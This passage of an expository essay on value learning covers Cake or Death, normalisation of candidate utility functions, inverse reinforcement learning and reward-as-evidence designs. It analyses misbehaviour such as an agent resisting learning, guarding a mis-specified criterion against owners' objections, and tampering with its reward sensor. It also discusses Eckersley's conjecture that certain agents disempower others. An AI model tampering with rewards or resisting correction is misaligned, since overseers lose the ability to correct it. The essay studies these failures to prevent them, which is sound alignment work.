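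To evaluate an action, the agent works out how probable each world is if it takes that action. It also works out the value each candidate utility function gives that world and the probability that the candidate is correct in that world. It multiplies these three numbers for each pair of world and candidate, then adds up the results. No machine could go through every pair one by one, but Armstrong points out that the agent does not need to store the worlds and candidates separately if it can estimate the weighted sum some other way.

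If a world settles every fact that bears on the value criterion, P(C(U) | w) is 1 for one candidate and 0 for all the others. Armstrong also allows values in between, so an agent can remain unsure which candidate is right even after collecting all the morally relevant information.

### Why the inner probability depends on the world

Armstrong shows what happens without this dependence in his Cake or Death example, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives probability 0.5 to a utility function that counts cakes and 0.5 to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which function is right and get a conclusive answer. If it does not ask, it will cause the deaths, because their expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the cake's is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

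Under the rule above, the agent scores the outcome in each world with the utility function that is right in that world. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than not asking is worth.

Suppose we replace P(C(U) | w) with P(C(U) | history so far, a_k), the probability given only what the agent already knows and the action it is considering. The agent can't predict the answer, so both probabilities are 0.5 in every world. The cake it would bake after the answer "cake" now scores 0.5 instead of 1, and the deaths it would cause after the answer "death" score 1.5 instead of 3.

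| Probability of each candidate depends on | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only present evidence and the action | 1 | 1.5 |

With the altered rule, the agent prefers not to ask because learning looks like a loss. It uses its present, uninformed mixture of values to judge what it would do once it was better informed. Armstrong remarks that this mistake is obvious in such a small model but easy to make without noticing. The correct rule removes this reason to avoid learning, though an agent that can foresee or influence the answer may have others.

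Dewey's rule passes this test, because the history h includes the answer. But Armstrong criticises Dewey's paper for not distinguishing between worlds that look the same to the agent. To see why this can matter, suppose a robot can bring a guest one of two lunch boxes. A cook who knows whether the guest likes fish or beans has packed the right one in a sealed box. The other box contains cheese, which scores 0.7 whichever the guest likes. The robot thinks fish and beans equally likely and will never find out which it delivered.

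The sealed box contains fish in the world where the guest likes fish and beans in the world where the guest likes beans, so it scores 1 in both. The rule over worlds therefore gives it a value of 1. Suppose the designers work with histories instead, and give each candidate utility function its average score for the history. The "fish" and "beans" functions then each give the sealed box 0.5, because it is equally likely to contain either food. The average of these two scores is also 0.5, so the robot brings the cheese. This calculation averages over the box's contents and the guest's tastes separately, which leaves out the fact that the two always match.

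### One complicated utility function

The inner sum in the rule over worlds gives one number for each world, so we can give it a name:

V(w) = Σ_U U(w) × P(C(U) | w)

A value learner takes exactly the actions of an agent that is certain its utility function is V. The inner sum in Dewey's rule is likewise a single function of h. In Cake or Death, V looks like this:

| Answer the agent receives | V if it bakes one cake | V if it causes three deaths |
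|---|---|---|
| "Cake is right" | 1 | 0 |
| "Death is right" | 0 | 3 |
| None, because it did not ask | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An agent with this table as its fixed utility function would ask, and then do what the answer indicated, without representing any uncertainty about values. More generally, every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function over histories, so uncertainty about utility functions does not make any new behaviour possible.

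The collapse into V also makes the earlier results about self-modification apply to value learners. A realistic agent, which judges its future by its present utility function, has no reason to replace V. Learning leaves V unchanged, because it changes only the agent's beliefs about which row of the table it is in. The altered rule in Cake or Death has no fixed V. It scores a cake at 0.5 before the answer and at 1 after the answer "cake", so the agent treats learning as replacing its utility function and resists it.

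If the designers got P(C(U) | w) wrong, however, the mistake is part of V, and the agent has as much reason to protect it as any other part. A robot whose value criterion gives too much weight to what visitors say will treat its owners' objections as evidence to weigh under that criterion, not as a reason to change it. Value learning therefore lets designers be unsure about U, but they must still know how the agent should resolve that uncertainty.

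The value learner's rule is still useful despite the collapse, because it gives designers a way to write V down. The table above has three rows, but a comparable table for a household robot would need a row for every combination of remarks, gestures and purchases that might reveal what the owners want. With the rule, the designers write the candidate utility functions and the criterion, and the rule generates V from them.

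The benefit depends on the probabilities responding to the world. If they were fixed at 0.5 in every world, V would be the average of the candidates. An agent with that V would learn nothing about values and would be no different from one whose designers had chosen a compromise.

### The missing common scale

Suppose a value learner gives probability 0.6 to U_1 and 0.4 to U_2, and can take one of two actions. Action A scores 1 under U_1 and 0 under U_2. Action B scores 0.2 under U_1 and 0.9 under U_2.

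| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_2 as written | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48 | A |
| U_2 doubled | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.84 | B |

An agent certain of U_2 would make the same choices, including choices between gambles, if U_2 were doubled. But the doubling makes the value learner switch from A to B, as would multiplying U_2 by any factor above 4/3. We can't learn the right factor by watching someone who always maximises U_2, because that person would act the same way with any factor.

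Adding a constant to U_2 is less troublesome. If every outcome scores 10 more under U_2, both actions gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 and their order stays the same. This holds only if the agent's actions cannot affect the probability of U_2. If B raised the expected probability of U_2 from 0.4 to 0.5, B would gain 5 from the constant, 1 more than the other action.

Economists met this problem long ago when adding up the preferences of different people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has a preference between coffee and tea, and Bob, who has one between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone don't define what it would mean for Alice's preference to be twice as strong as Bob's. The article treats uncertainty about moral theories as a formally identical problem. Philosophers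 who study that uncertainty often recommend maximising expected choice-worthiness, where an option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. This expectation is the value learner's inner sum, with moral theories in place of candidate utility functions.

Sometimes we can use something the candidates agree on to set a common scale. Suppose both of the robot's candidates value a clean kitchen, but one gives noise a small penalty and the other a large one. It seems natural to give the clean kitchen the same value in both, which makes the noise penalties comparable too. But the result can depend heavily on which point of agreement we pick.

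Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If we scale the two theories to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, then giving each of eight billion people one more unit of wellbeing is worth 1 on the average view and eight billion on the total view. The total view then determines the answer to almost every practical question about population size, even if the agent thinks that view is improbable. If we instead scale them to agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, the same improvement is still worth 1 on the average view but only 8 × 10^(−91) on the total view, so the average view determines almost everything.

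### Range and variance

When the candidates have no natural point of agreement, designers can rescale them all by the same statistical rule. The best-known rule, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-min normalisation, equalises the range by rescaling each function so that its maximum is 1 and its minimum is 0. Ted Lockhart proposed a version of this for moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a function's values spread around their mean. This means dividing each function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

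The two rules differ when one candidate utility function sorts options into two classes and another has a few extreme values. Suppose U_1 is 1 if the robot keeps its promises and 0 if it breaks one. U_2 measures the household's comfort and is 10 or −10 in ordinary cases, 100 if the robot prevents a fire, and −100 if it causes one. There are ten options. Half of them keep every promise. One prevents a fire, one causes a fire, and the other eight are split evenly between 10 and −10 on U_2. The robot must choose between keeping a promise but reducing comfort, which scores 1 on U_1 and −10 on U_2, and breaking it to increase comfort, which scores 0 and 10. The table also shows the same choice with 1,000 options, where still only one prevents a fire and only one causes a fire.

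| Rule | Number of options | Difference according to U_1 | Difference according to U_2 | Robot breaks the promise if P(U_2) is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Range | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Variance | 10 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Variance | 1,000 | 2 | 1.83 | 0.52 |

Range normalisation divides U_2 by 200 because of the two fires, however rare they are among the options. Ordinary differences in comfort then count for almost nothing compared with a broken promise. Variance normalisation accounts for how rare the extremes are.

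Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a more dramatic example against range normalisation. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, lying is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Range normalisation therefore implies that Sophie should not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

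The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected to the range rule and suggested alternatives that seem just as natural. Sen's amounts to equalising the distance from the mean to the minimum, and Sepielli's equalises the distance from the mean to the maximum. Both treat mirror-image functions unequally. Suppose one function gives nine options 0 and the tenth −10, so its mean is −1, while another gives nine options 0 and the tenth +10, so its mean is 1. The distance from mean to maximum is 1 for the first function and 9 for the second. Sepielli's rule would therefore give the first function nine times the weight of the second, relative to their original scales, and Sen's would do the reverse.

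### The case for variance

The article's positive argument starts from a principle of "equal say", which requires that equally probable candidate utility functions have equal influence on the agent's decisions. A candidate that gives every option the same value has no influence, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a candidate's influence by how far it is from being uniform.

With two options, we can draw each function as a point in a plane. In the earlier example, U_1 is the point (1, 0.2) and U_2 is (0, 0.9). The uniform functions form the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). U_1 is about 0.57 from this line and U_2 is about 0.64 from it. Doubling U_2 doubles its distance to 1.27. In general, a function's distance from the line is proportional to its standard deviation, so functions at equal distances have equal variance.

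This result depends on using straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest deviation for any single option, the same argument supports equalising the range. If we add up the deviations, it supports equalising the average distance from the median. The article concedes that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

The article also presents an argument from voting. Suppose we know nothing about how probability will be divided among the candidate utility functions, and we give one of them slightly more. The candidates have equal say if this improves the expected outcome by the same amount whichever candidate gets the extra probability, measured on that candidate's own normalised scale. Only variance normalisation has this property. If we count only how often the extra probability changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument favours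 a different rule, which equalises the average difference between two options. Variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments can support, which counts in its favour, though each argument depends on a choice of assumptions.

One objection to equal say is that fairness concerns people, and nobody can be unfair to a theory. If a candidate implies that little is at stake, perhaps the agent should represent it that way. The objection seems strong when the candidates are hypotheses about one person. If a robot is unsure whether its owner finds noise mildly annoying or unbearable, equalising the two utility functions would discard some of the information it needs. Equal say is more attractive when there is no fact about how the candidates compare, or when the designers want to stop some candidates from dominating. Proponents of equal say disagree about whether it also tells us how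 theories really compare.

### Which options count?

Any statistical rule needs a set of options over which to calculate the range or variance. Narrow methods use only the options in the present decision, while broad methods use all the options the agent might ever face. In a choice between two actions, narrow normalisation makes the difference between them equally large for every candidate utility function that is not indifferent. The agent then always chooses the action favoured by the candidates with the greater total probability, however much is at stake according to the others.

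Narrow methods can also make the agent's choices cyclic. Suppose three equally probable candidates rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three rank A above B, so the agent chooses A over B. For the same reason, it chooses B over C and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow statistical method leads to such cycles in some cases.

They therefore recommend broad methods, which also allow a decision to matter more to one candidate than to another. Whether to lie, for example, may matter far more to a follower of Kant than to a utilitarian. Averaging over all the options an agent might face requires a weight for each one, and the article suggests using the agent's prior probabilities, from before it had any evidence. The authors admit that this is hard to apply, but they regard their method as a standard of correct choice, which need not be a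 usable procedure.

That prior is another influential choice for a value learner's designers. In the fire example, the threshold for breaking a promise fell from 0.82 to 0.52 when we added 990 options that the robot was not considering. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the same research, states that no acceptable normalisation avoids this kind of dependence on irrelevant alternatives. An acceptable normalisation does not simply follow one candidate utility function, and it never leads the agent to choose an option when another is better according to some candidates and worse according to none.

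The post adds that no such normalisation is immune to lying. If the candidate utility functions are several people's reports of their own preferences, some of those people can gain by misreporting. The post also says that the search for a principled method "failed" in a certain sense, whereas the article concludes more confidently that variance normalisation is uniquely best.

Replacing normalisation with another way of combining the candidates does not avoid the issue. According to the post, every outcome that respects unanimity in the way just described also maximises some weighted sum of the utilities, apart from ties. For example, a designer who combines the candidates through a bargaining procedure has indirectly chosen a set of weights.

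### Can one extreme candidate dominate?

If designers do not rescale the candidate utility functions, a very improbable one can determine nearly every decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an agent that is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and assigns the remaining 0.0001% to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it brings a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives. If both theories give the same value to saving a life, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10^(−6) × 10^100 = 10^94 lives. The agent would refuse to lie even to save everyone on Earth.

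This resembles de Blanc's result about unbounded utility, except that the large numbers come from the candidate utility functions rather than the environment. In an infinite pool weighted by program length, the sum over candidates may not converge even if each candidate is bounded, because short programs can define functions with enormous bounds.

Range normalisation prevents this. Once every function lies between 0 and 1, a candidate with a probability of one in a million can change the expected utility of an action by at most one millionth. Variance normalisation gives no such guarantee. A function that is zero except on a one-in-a-trillion option can have a standard deviation of 1 and give that option a value of about a million. If the option becomes available, that function may determine whether the agent takes it, even if the agent gives the function a probability of only one in ten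 thousand.

Whether that is a defect depends on the case. A candidate that assigns almost no value to anything except preventing nuclear war should perhaps determine the agent's choice on the rare occasions when that choice affects the risk of war. Range normalisation would limit the candidate's influence even then, but Sophie's case shows that a large range can also give an improbable candidate too much influence over everyday choices. Designers therefore have to choose between limiting every candidate's influence and letting influence grow with the stakes.

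### What if there is no common scale?

Some philosophers hold that comparisons of value between moral theories are never, or almost never, possible. John Broome, who thinks they are almost never possible, writes that different theories measure the value of a change in population in their own units, which may not be comparable. These philosophers generally conclude that we should not maximise expected choice-worthiness. Normalisation might still be useful as a convention for reaching a decision, much as a voting system can be useful without measuring how strongly people feel.

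One alternative that needs no common scale is to act on the most probable candidate, a rule the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman call "My Favourite Theory". In the two-action example, the agent would take A whether or not we doubled U_2. But the choice depends on how we divide up the candidates. If we split U_1 into two slightly different versions with probability 0.3 each, U_2 becomes the most probable at 0.4, and the agent takes B. An agent following this rule also ignores a 40% chance that an action is a disaster.

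Eckersley raises a more general objection in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which would apply even if there were a common scale. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. His argument uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain principles that most people find compelling.

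The simplest of these theorems can be illustrated with four populations. Population W has a million people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. In population X, the same million people are at 101, and there are also a great many others whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. Population Y has as many people as X, all at level 2. Population Z has the same number, all at level 3. Four principles then conflict:

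- Adding lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, does not make things worse. So X is at least as good as W.
- If there are enough people at the bottom, equality just above the lowest level is at least as good as great inequality. So Y is at least as good as X.
- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is better. So Z is better than Y.
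- Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If W is such a population, W is at least as good as Z.

Together, these comparisons imply that W is better than itself. No number is greater than itself, so any utility function over populations must violate at least one of the principles.

Eckersley argues that learning values from people does not help if the result is still a single utility function. The people who supervise the learning share the conflicting principles, so their judgments will reflect the conflict. His objection applies to the value learner because its rule reduces to the single utility function V. V ranks all worlds in one order, however many candidates the agent considers, so it must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley also rejects exchange rates between total and average wellbeing, because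 a rate that seems sensible for today's population could let one dominate the other if technology allowed a much larger population.

He proposes making the agent's objective explicitly uncertain. One version lets the agent treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. In a cycle like the one above, at least two of the comparisons must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Another version assigns a probability to one outcome being better than another. Any single ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one principle is violated with probability 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n + 1 steps, this minimum is 1/(n + 1).

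A value learner already contains the second kind of uncertainty, since adding up the probabilities of all the candidate utility functions that rank A above B gives the probability that A is better. Eckersley therefore disagrees with the step that averages the candidates' scores. One of his suggested rules takes the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next one's by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. With a margin of 0.3, the agent in the two-action example would ask, because A's probability of 0.6 exceeds B's 0.4 by only 0.2. Doubling U_2 doesn't change this result, so the rule needs no common scale. However, it ignores how much better or worse one action might be.

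The theorems do not make it irrational to have a utility function. A designer can give up one of the principles, and some philosophers defend doing so. Eckersley replies that building that choice into a powerful system would be irresponsible without any consensus on which principle to give up. But an agent that regards two outcomes as incomparable still has to choose what to do. Eckersley lists options including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking people, and concedes that none is ideal. He also accepts that rules based on an uncertain ranking will sometimes violate the principles, if only through inaction, but claims that the violations would at least not systematically favour one objective over the others.

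Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This contrast is hard to state for an agent that maximises expected utility, because a value learner behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of V. Whether it leaves other people in control depends on how V values worlds where they are in control, which in turn depends on the candidate utility functions, their scales, and the evidence the agent uses to choose among them.

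## What counts as evidence about the right utility function?

The value learner's rule doesn't determine what the agent should do until the agent's designers choose a value criterion and specify how observations relate to it. If a robot's owner closes the kitchen door while the robot is vacuuming, the robot could raise the probability of "quiet", lower it or leave it unchanged, and still follow the rule.

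Bostrom illustrates the idea of a criterion with a sealed envelope. Somebody writes down a set of values, seals them in the envelope, and gives an agent the goal of realising them. The agent cannot look inside, so it has to work out what that person probably wrote. The right utility function is the one described in the envelope, and anything the agent learns about the person who wrote it is evidence about that function. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, remarks that such an agent would have little incentive to harm people while pursuing its goal, because it would think that doing so probably violates those values.

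Nobody has written human values on a sheet of paper, so designers need something other than the envelope to determine which values are right. *Superintelligence 21* lists several proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's defines the right values as whatever people are talking about when they use a particular word. Paul Christiano's defines them as what a simulated copy of a specific person would report as his values, given an enormous amount of computing power. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" directs the agent to the values of some other AI elsewhere in the universe. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, comments that a criterion "pushes most of the problem back a step", since it is a mystery how to specify one in detail and how the agent should update its probabilities, though there has been more progress on the updating.

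### Watching what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person values from how the person acts. Let b be the person's action and U(b) its expected utility according to candidate U. By Bayes' rule,

P(U | b) = P(U) × P(b | U) / Σ_U′ P(U′) × P(b | U′)

The agent also needs P(b | U), the probability that someone with utility function U would do b. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they make mistakes, but fewer when a mistake costs more:

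P(b | U) = e^(βU(b)) / Σ_b′ e^(βU(b′))

When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is very large, the person almost always takes the best action.

Suppose an owner can vacuum this evening or leave the floor alone. Under the candidate utility function "clean", vacuuming scores 2 and leaving it alone scores 0. Under "quiet", vacuuming scores 0 and leaving it alone scores 1. With β = 1, the owner leaves the floor alone with probability 1/(e² + 1), or about 0.12, under "clean", and e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, under "quiet". If the robot starts with both candidates at 0.5 and sees the owner leave the floor alone, the probability of "quiet" rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. A second such evening raises it to about 0.97.

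The frequency of a person's mistakes does not by itself show how strongly they prefer one thing to another, so it does not supply the missing common scale. Because β multiplies U throughout the formula, behaviour reveals only their product, and a careless person with strong preferences acts exactly like a careful person with weak ones.

Even unlimited data about a noisily rational person leaves other questions open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for the case where rewards depend on a state s and an action b. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

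r′(s, b) = r(s, b) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected value of Φ in the next state)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The added terms cancel over a lifetime, except for Φ of the first state, which is the same whatever the person does.

This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose people in a hall choose door A, which leads to a kitchen worth 1, over door B, which leads to a garden worth 0. A reward of 5 for taking door A and −4 for being in the kitchen fits their behaviour equally well, because the total is still 1. If builders swap the two rooms, door B is better under the original reward, but door A is still better under the other, with a total of 5. Watching which door people choose after the swap would distinguish the two rewards. In general, an agent can resolve this kind of ambiguity by observing optimal behaviour in enough different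 environments.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the reward in states the person has no chance of reaching. For example, an owner whose house has never been on fire gives the robot no direct evidence about the value of preventing fires. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from those that fit the behaviour, and studies how accurately data can recover it. The rule makes the target definite, but it is a convention, not something learned about the person.

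A weaker aim is to find a reward that predicts behaviour well enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes this approach to games in which one player responds to another. It looks for a reward under which the responding player would react in about the same way as under the true reward. Even this can be impossible to achieve to arbitrary accuracy when the data come from a single pair of policies.

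### Preference or mistake?

In a test called "Less Is More", a child points to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receives the treats on the other tray. Sotala (2016) reports in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. An agent that assumed the children were noisily rational would conclude, after enough trials, that they want fewer treats.

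The household robot can make the same error. If an owner who loves a clean floor forgets to vacuum five evenings in a row, the update above makes "quiet" more than 8,000 times as probable as "clean". *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality can do worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. With a correct model of the person's bias, however, irrational behaviour was more informative than rational behaviour in three test domains, because it varied more with what the person wanted. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presents a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid world. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the model produced a range of explanations similar to people's.

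Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent cannot find the correct model of a person's biases from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a utility function U and a planner p, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns U into a policy π = p(U). They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the agent knows π exactly, but many pairs (p, U) still produce the same π.

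| Planner | Utility function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the utility function is | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for acting as π does, otherwise 0 | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for acting as π does, otherwise 0 | The person always does what they least want |
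| The true planner, applied to the negative of its input | −U | The person wants the opposite of what we thought |

Every utility function fits a person's policy π, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and follows π. More observations do not help us choose between these pairs, since they all produce the same behavior in every situation. An agent that picks one of the utility functions and acts on it may incur at least half the maximum possible loss.

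Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as AIXI does, does not solve this problem. Any pair that fits contains enough information to compute π, and each of the first three pairs in the table adds only a few lines of code to π, so no other pair that fits can be much shorter than these three. The fourth pair is about as long as the true one because it differs only by two minus signs. They also argue that counting computing time in the measure of simplicity does not avoid the problem.

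A value learner averages its candidate utility functions, so if U and −U have equal weight, they cancel and the agent has no preference between any two worlds. Suppose a candidate's weight halves with each extra bit of program length. If the program for −U is one bit longer than the program for U, U gets weight 2/3 and −U gets 1/3, which leaves U at a third of its original strength. If it is one bit shorter, the agent pursues −U. The agent's goal then depends on single bits of program length, which depend on the choice of programming language.

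Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. Such a pair has to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Judgments about what counts as rational also vary between cultures and even within one person. This part of the argument is less convincing, because it shows that a reasonable pair is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If behaviour does come from goals and a flawed planner, the shortest program might contain both. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the pair with −U.

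Evidence could also come from inside the person, from the algorithm that produces her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player who calls a bet while holding a strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging her opponent Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be judging from his confidence that he has the better cards. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would show which explanation is right if it contained a clearly labelled estimate of the odds. But a brain has no such labels, and even if it did, we would have to know that they mean what they seem to mean.

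People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People cannot have learned these beliefs from observation alone. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes one such assumption, that people's values are related as means to ends. An agent that knows what somebody cares about most could then infer that the person wants to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy those things, even if no such catastrophe has ever happened.

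Sotala uses a legal example to show why the reasons behind a preference matter. American law once gave landowners control of all the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, settling whether owners could forbid flights required knowing why people wanted this right, not just that they wanted it. Flights high overhead take little from a landowner, so the reasons for the right gave little reason to forbid them.

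The assumption that people have utility functions is also disputed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that rational choice theory is about what people should do to maximise utility, not what they care about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar objection to assistance games, in which a machine estimates the utility function of the person it is helping. It also points out that somebody may choose A over B out of deep commitment, whim or social conformity, or because they misunderstood the options. A wider set of planners can represent these possibilities, but the choice of planners is still a normative assumption.

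### Reward as a clue

A reward can also serve as evidence about the right utility function instead of being the goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that takes one action a, which leads to a world w. A person with the true utility function sends a reward equal to the utility of w, and the agent receives r, which may differ if it has tampered with its sensor. The agent treats r as if it were honest and updates by

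P(U | w, r) = P(U) × [U(w) = r] / Q(r | w)

The bracket is 1 if the candidate gives w a utility of exactly r, and 0 otherwise. Q(r | w) is the total prior probability of the candidates that do so. The update therefore eliminates every candidate that disagrees with the reward. The agent values an action at

Σ_w P(w | a) × Σ_r P(r | w) × Σ_U P(U | w, r) × U(w)

where P(r | w) is the probability of receiving r according to the agent's model of the world, which includes its sensor.

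Without a further condition, this agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. All the candidates that remain after the update give w a utility of r, so the last sum equals r and the whole expression is the expected reward.

The remedy is to allow only actions for which P(r | w) = Q(r | w), for every reward r and every world w that might result. What the agent expects its sensor to report must match what its candidates predict. For such actions, the two quantities cancel when we average the updated probability of U over the possible rewards, which leaves P(U). The value of the action becomes

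Σ_w P(w | a) × Σ_U P(U) × U(w)

Reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing from a false reward, but it can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Deciding to look in a fridge should not change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

The paper gives the example of a chess agent that is unsure whether losing is bad. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to candidate utility function U_1, under which a loss has utility −1, and probability 1/3 to U_2, under which a loss has utility 1. A neutral position has utility 0 under both.

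| Result | Sensor | Allowed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | Honest | Yes | 0 |
| Loss | Honest | Yes | 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 |
| Loss | Always reports 1 | No | 1 |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, which seems to prove that U_2 is right. The restriction prevents this because the sensor would report 1 with certainty, while the candidates give that report a probability of only 1/3.

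The result assumes that the agent's predictions of reward agree with its prior over utility functions whenever the sensor is honest, and that at least one allowed action exists. To derive a matching prior, the designers need a few situations in which they know the sensor is honest, but they do not need to recognise every form of tampering. The proof covers only a single action and a single reward, and it does not rule out a utility function that assigns value to tampering for its own sake.

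Some tampering passes the test. A sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, where every candidate predicts 0. If U_1 and U_2 were equally probable, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass after a loss, and the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. Neither kind of tampering raises the value of the action, so the agent has no incentive to tamper in either way. The paper therefore assumes that sensors work correctly unless the agent deliberately interferes with them.

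In a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. The restricted agent recovered the prior accurately from two states with true sensors, and under most settings the test excluded every state with a false sensor. The simulation is a useful check on the algebra, but the agent could choose its state directly and did not have to learn how its world worked.

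### What people say

The same framework covers statements if we replace the reward with an answer and specify how probable each answer is under each candidate utility function. An answer is informative to the extent that these probabilities differ. Suppose an owner says "thank you" after 90% of the jobs they wanted and 20% of those they did not. If the robot initially thought the owner was as likely to have wanted a job as not, a "thank you" raises the probability that they wanted it from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If the robot has pestered the owner into saying "thank you" after 95% of jobs, whether wanted or not, hearing it leaves the probability at 0.5.

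*Superintelligence 21* uses this to distinguish value learning from reward. An agent rewarded by the word "friendly" wants to hear it as often as possible, whereas a value learner treats the word as evidence about something it can't observe directly. Tricking a person into saying the word makes it worse evidence. A commenter there objects that an agent trained on examples of people shouting "Friendly!" might conclude that it should torture someone until they shout it. The reply is that the shouting is an effect of what the agent cares about, so forcing someone to shout doesn't bring that thing about.

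The reply is correct if the agent already has the right model of why people say things. But if the agent has to learn that model from examples in which everyone spoke freely, the examples fit both interpretations. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares lists such unforeseen inductions among the open problems of learning values from labelled examples.

Honest answers can mislead too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An agent that ignored this would mistake an effect of question order for a fact about the person's values.

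### The prior and the missing candidate

Where the evidence cannot separate two candidates, the prior decides between them permanently. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the extent of this freedom explicit for a noisily rational person with policy π. Choose any function ν of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is optimal and ν is the value of being in each state. Leaving out the dependence on time, it is

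r(s, b) = log π(b | s) + ν(s) − γ × (expected value of ν in the next state)

To choose among these rewards, the paper uses priors that favour sparse rewards or rewards of low rank, meaning ones built from few components. These priors are reasonable when an engineer knows that the task has such a structure, but nobody knows whether human values as a whole have it.

Evidence can also mislead the robot when the right utility function is not among its candidates. Suppose the only candidates are "clean", which predicts that the owner vacuums on 90% of days, and "quiet", which predicts 20%. The owner likes a clean floor but does not vacuum when the baby is asleep, which is half the time. After ten days with vacuuming and ten without, the odds favour "quiet" by about 315 to 1, so the robot is 99.7% sure of a wrong utility function. More evidence of the same kind will make it surer. Armstrong and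 Mindermann warn that a misspecified model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

The robot could notice the problem by checking its predictions against what it observes. If "quiet" were right, the chance of vacuuming on ten or more days out of 20 would be about 0.3%. Updating by Bayes' rule does not include this check, because it only compares the candidates with one another. A larger pool is less likely to omit the right function, but it also contains more functions that fit the same evidence, so the conclusion depends more on the prior.

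### Can a final goal be learned at all?

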